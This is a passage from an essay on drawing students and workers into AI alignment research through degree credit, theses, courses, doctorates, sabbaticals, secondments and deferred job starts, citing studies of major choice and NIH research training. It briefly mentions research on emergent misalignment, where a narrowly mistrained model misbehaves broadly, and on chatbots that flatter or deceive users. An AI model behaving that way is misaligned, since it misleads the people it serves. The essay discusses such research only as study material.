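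The two remedies affect who tries for alignment posts. Meera, the hypothetical student in India, could take a campus job at 2 million rupees a year or try for an alignment post at 3 million. She has a 30 per cent chance of getting the post and would earn 1.4 million if she failed. Suppose 100 students are in her position. A third of them have a 60 per cent chance and the rest have 15 per cent, but none of them knows which group she is in, and each would find out by writing a thesis on alignment.

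| | Students who try | Succeed | Fail | Average pay of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 million rupees |
| Thesis | 33 | 20 | 13 | 2.12 million |
| Right to return to the campus job | 100 | 30 | 70 | 2.3 million |

With a right to return, everyone should try, because they lose nothing by failing. The field gets ten more researchers than with the thesis, but 70 people fail instead of 13, and each of them takes up a mentor's time. The 100 theses need supervisors too, but universities already pay professors to supervise them. A real thesis would also be a much less reliable test than this example assumes.

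### One required paper, or a visitor for 15 minutes

It is hard to tell from ordinary courses whether coursework changes careers, because students choose the courses that interest them. At the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, first-year students must write a paper in business, economics or law before they choose a major. Nearly half put business first, but only a third of each class can have it. In *Exposure to Academic Fields and College Major Choice*, Fricke, Grogger and Steinmayr (2018) studied what happened to students who wanted business but did not get it. A computer program filled the business places by going down a list of each class. The list's order depended on when students had bid for class times months earlier. Nobody knew then that the timing would affect the assignment, so which paper a student got was close to chance.

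The researchers compared 3,229 students who had all ranked business first, economics second and law third. Writing the economics paper raised the share who chose economics as a major by 2.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. About 6 per cent of the whole group chose economics. Writing the law paper raised the share who chose law by 1.6 points from a very low base, but that result is less certain.

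The effect in economics came from papers on topics most people wouldn't think of as economics. Fricke and colleagues concluded that students had learned the subject was broader than they had thought. An assignment in alignment might likewise have the most effect on a student who thinks alignment is about killer robots and has to test whether a chatbot flatters its users.

Simply comparing everyone who wrote on economics with everyone who wrote on business gives a gap of 13.5 points, five times the real effect, because most of the economics writers had asked for economics.

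By graduation the estimated effect had shrunk to 1.6 points, which Fricke and colleagues couldn't distinguish from either zero or the original 2.7. If a compulsory machine learning course gave 1,000 students one alignment assignment with the same effects, about 27 more would choose to specialise in alignment, and perhaps 16 of those would still be doing so when they graduated. That is a lot for one assignment, but a student who chooses economics over business at the same university gives up very little, whereas one who enters alignment may give up a secure job.

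A visiting speaker costs even less. Porter and Serra (2020), in *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, randomly chose four of ten introductory economics classes at Southern Methodist University in Texas. Two women who had majored in economics there each spoke to those classes for 15 minutes about their careers. The researchers compared how the visited classes and the others had changed from the year before. The visits raised the share of women who majored in economics by 8 percentage points, from 9 per cent, and had no effect on men. Most of the additional women would otherwise have studied humanities.

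Half an hour probably doesn't usually have this large an effect. The study covered only ten classes, and the visited ones happened to have fewer women and lower grades, which the researchers had to adjust for. Patnaik, Pauley and colleagues (2024), in *The impacts of same and opposite gender alumni speakers on interest in economics*, found that speakers raised enrolment in the next economics course by only about 2 percentage points, compared with 11 for women in Texas. Speakers mainly influenced students of their own gender. In an earlier version, which the blog Marginal Revolution (2023) quotes, male speakers raised men's enrolment by 36 per cent and female speakers raised women's by 40 per cent.

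Porter and Serra let two female economics students choose the speakers from a list of 18 former students. An alignment organisation could do the same instead of sending its most senior researcher. Men far outnumber women in alignment, so whoever is free will usually be a man, who may have little effect on the women in the audience.

### Research training that counted as military service

A much more intensive training programme suggests what longer exposure can do. During the Vietnam War, the American armed forces drafted most newly qualified doctors, but a doctor could instead spend two or three years learning research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). This counted as military service and, for some specialties, towards clinical training. The programme worked much like degree credit, because the time counted towards something the doctor had to do anyway.

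*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2021) compares 1,929 men who attended the NIH's Associate Training Program with 1,146 who reached the interview stage but did not attend. All were interviewed between 1965 and 1975. The 2019 version of the study reports that 69 per cent of those who attended went into a research job afterwards, compared with 46 per cent of those who didn't. Adjusting for medical school, earlier publications and other differences reduced the gap to 15 to 21 percentage points. Those who attended also published 60 to 68 per cent more over their careers, largely because more of them became researchers.

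Even after the adjustment, interviewers may have picked applicants for promise that the index cards didn't record. The researchers had hoped to use the draft lottery, which would have been close to an experiment, but a doctor's lottery number didn't predict whether he attended. Selection is less likely to explain the whole gap, though, because the effect on publications was at least as large among applicants who had never published, and people involved in choosing the trainees remembered having very little to go on.

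When the draft ended, the number of trainees fell from 229 in 1973 to 108 in 1976, which showed how much the arrangement had mattered to applicants. Anthony Fauci, who later ran the government's infectious disease institute, said he had joined because "I didn't have any choice", and thought he would otherwise have become an ordinary doctor in New York. The trainees could also go back to medicine, and many did. The share in research had fallen from 69 to 52 per cent by the end of their careers.

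An alignment course is a much weaker intervention than two years at what was then perhaps the world's best medical research centre. Woodcock, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening participation*, studied two NIH programmes closer to what an ordinary university could offer. The programmes gave undergraduates from underrepresented minorities a research mentor, help applying to graduate school, and some money. The researchers matched participants with similar students and followed 743 people for 20 years. In the larger programme, 20 per cent of participants completed a doctorate, compared with 10 per cent of the matched students. In the smaller, more selective one, the figures were 34 and 15 per cent.

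These differences probably overstate the effect. Participants in the selective programme had somewhat better grades and stronger research ambitions than their matches, though most of the difference remained after adjusting for both across the two programmes. The researchers also dropped 131 comparison students with support from other sources. Some of those may have been the keenest, and excluding them would make the comparison group look less successful. Still, even half the measured effect would be large for a programme that students can join without leaving their degrees.

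### What universities offer in alignment

In winter 2024, the instructor of one alignment course believed it was only the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course (*About This Course* (2024)). Such courses are no longer rare. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026), on AI alignment, carried 3 credits in the spring, and the university offered it again in the autumn. The University of California, Santa Barbara taught *AI Alignment* (2026) in the winter. In Toronto, the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) had room for 60 graduate students, in person or online, and was free to those from its sponsoring universities. It had no formal prerequisites and was graded entirely on a research project.

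Harvard's first AI safety course, which the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught in autumn 2025, is the best documented. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by its head teaching assistant, 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took part, half of them experienced undergraduates. Applicants had to reproduce a published result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit starts to misbehave more widely. Those admitted then reproduced a second paper with a change of their own and finished with a research project. The university put the papers and posters online, partly so that students could show them to employers, who can judge more from them than from a grade.

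*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week graduate elective at a science and engineering university in Japan, which 35 students took in 2024. The course involved no programming. Groups of students chose a way in which an AI system might fail, planned how to test for it and suggested remedies. One project later became a workshop paper at ICLR. Tan and colleagues found that courses elsewhere in Japan concentrated more on ethics and general knowledge of AI.

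A thesis or final project lets a student go further without the university having to create a course. For their final project, two students in India, Basotia and Kashyap J, studied how AI systems go wrong in Indian schools and in lending. Their paper, *Developing AI Safety Benchmarks and Databases in the Indian Context*, lists three professors as advisers and describes a database of harms and a test for bias in education. This is AI safety in the wider sense, but students could use the same arrangement to study whether models deceive their users, if a professor was willing to supervise the work.

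No published study seems to have followed the students of a credited alignment course into their later jobs. Harvard's evidence comes from two surveys with 35 and 21 replies, and the Japanese course had 19. Most students liked the courses and some said they were more interested in safety research, but people often say this at the end of a good course. Harvard turned away or lost about 200 of the people who filled in its form. If it kept their entry homework, someone could use the scores to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out.

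### Easy marks and out-of-date courses

Once a course carries credit, some students will take it because it looks easy, which may leave them more time for other courses. In the St. Gallen study, students who had to write about law got better marks in business than those who wrote about business, possibly because law papers follow a template and left them more time to study. Harvard dealt with students seeking easy credit by making the entry homework hard and giving grades little weight. The teaching assistant thought the course would have gone less well with only undergraduates, because it relied on students wanting to learn.

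But a course that admits only keen students will mostly teach people who were already heading for alignment. The St. Gallen students whose choices changed had asked to write about something else, and Fauci went to the NIH to avoid a worse posting. A university could run a selective seminar for students who want to do research and set a single assignment in a large compulsory course for everyone else. Students looking for an easy mark would do no harm there, since they have to take the course anyway.

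AI is making students' work harder to check. Harvard asked students to reproduce published results because a teacher can quickly see whether they have succeeded. It also required them to change something in the original, so that they couldn't just run an AI coding tool on the published code. The teaching assistant expected that AI might eventually make this too easy as well. It probably has, since less than a year later Chen and colleagues' agents were inventing and testing new training methods. A short conversation with each student about the project would be a better test, but it would take more of the teachers' time.

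Universities are also slow to change what they teach. *AI Degrees on the Rise* calls the usual process, in which professors learn a topic, propose a course and wait for a committee, "poorly matched" to the pace of AI. A fixed syllabus approved in 2024 would already omit much of what alignment researchers now discuss. Seminars have less of this problem because the teacher can replace next week's reading with a new paper. Harvard's course relied heavily on guest lecturers who were doing the research themselves. Toronto's arrangement also spares other universities from creating their own course.

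Finding teachers may be harder than getting approval. Harvard's course had a professor and four assistants for 70 students, and the head assistant had to limit project meetings to 30 minutes. Someone who makes grants at Coefficient Giving offered to help other universities with administrative costs, but they would still need a professor who knows the subject. One reader of the Harvard account thought people who are very worried about AI seldom get to teach such courses, because few of them hold posts in computer science departments. Another reader worried that Barak's ties to OpenAI would make the course less critical of AI companies. Some students wanted more time to challenge the guest speakers.

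### Doctorates

A doctorate provides credit, an income and several years of supervision. Students can do one on alignment in an ordinary computer science department if they find a willing supervisor, and some funders pay for this directly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, offers PhD fellowships that cover tuition and a stipend for up to five years. Britain funds doctoral centres, including one at the University of York that trains researchers in the safety of autonomous systems. With five years of funding, students don't have to renew a grant every six months, and any employer recognises the degree.

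A student's research questions may stop mattering before her funding ends. A student who began in autumn 2021 planned her research a year before ChatGPT came out and would have finished in 2026, when companies were using AI agents for much of their own research. Early training can also be hard to leave behind. The NIH trainees were still doing a distinctive kind of laboratory-based research decades later, which was an advantage because medicine still needed it. The same habit could hold back someone who spends five years on a method that stops being useful.

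Besides changing topic or leaving early, a doctoral student may be able to take a term's leave for a fellowship and return to her funding and supervisor if the fellowship goes badly. A six-month master's thesis is much less likely to go out of date than a doctoral one, and it may be long enough for a student to find out whether she likes the work.

### Keeping a job open

For people who already have a job, the best evidence that a right to return matters is still the Canadian study of maternity leave. Few countries let employees return to their jobs after trying a new career. Gottlieb and colleagues mention Sweden as an exception. Workers there can take up to six months' leave to start a business and then go back to their jobs. The business must not compete with the employer, which could rule out an engineer at an AI company who wanted to start a rival research group.

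The Swedish law doesn't fit alignment work well. A fellowship isn't a business, though a researcher who set up as self-employed and lived on grants might qualify. Six months of leave would cover the 12 weeks of MATS and the first 14 weeks of an extension. Extensions last at least six months, so the engineer would have to choose between the old job and the new work partway through the extension. Sweden also gives employees a right to study leave, which an engineer could probably use for a university course in alignment. Credit for the course would then help secure the right to return.

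A secondment lets someone work for another organisation while remaining employed by their own. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, for example, lets American professors work at a federal agency for up to two years, and sometimes four, before returning to their universities. A bank could similarly lend a security engineer to an alignment nonprofit for six months. The engineer would risk little, but the bank would need a reason to agree, such as wanting someone who understands how AI agents fail. The bank would probably want her back, so secondments may be better at spreading knowledge than at getting people to change careers.

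Sabbaticals could do more to ease the shortage of supervisors. Many professors can take a year away from teaching about every seven years, on full or partial salary. A mathematician could spend that year on one of the problems Levine lists. She could then return to her permanent post and supervise theses on alignment, so her return wouldn't be a loss to the field. Many NIH trainees likewise became professors and trained younger doctors in the kind of research they had learned at NIH.

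### A student with one hiring season

Sabbaticals, secondments and the Swedish leave all require a job, so they can't help someone like Meera, who is about to look for her first. Degree credit can help her if it comes early enough. A final-year thesis may not teach her much before placement interviews begin in December. She would learn more before she has to choose if she did a project in her third year or over the summer before her final year. Some students need that summer for an internship that may lead to a job offer, so a project during term would be safer.

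Taking leave from the degree is riskier. If a term away makes her miss the December interviews, she may have to wait a year for the next round and lose about 2 million rupees in pay. She would also need to check that her institute would let her register with the following class.

A later start date is probably the most practical arrangement. If she accepted a campus job due to begin in July and the employer let her start the following January, she could attend an autumn programme such as the Singapore fellowship. She would lose half a year's pay, or 1 million rupees, but the stipend would replace about 800,000 of that before living costs. If she did well, she could look for an alignment post. Otherwise, she would still have a job to go to, as Warby Parker's founders did. The employer might accept the risk that she never arrives if it particularly wanted her, but a large company hiring hundreds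 of graduates has little reason to make exceptions.

Her institute could help by letting graduates return to placement after a research fellowship. Some institutes already make exceptions for founders, so the change would need only a few words in an existing policy. If IIT Bombay's experience with founders is a guide, few students would use the option and it would place little burden on the institute.

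Fellowships could change their own dates too. If organisers made some offers in November for the following autumn, a student would know before her first interview whether she had a place, and could ask about a later start date before accepting a job.
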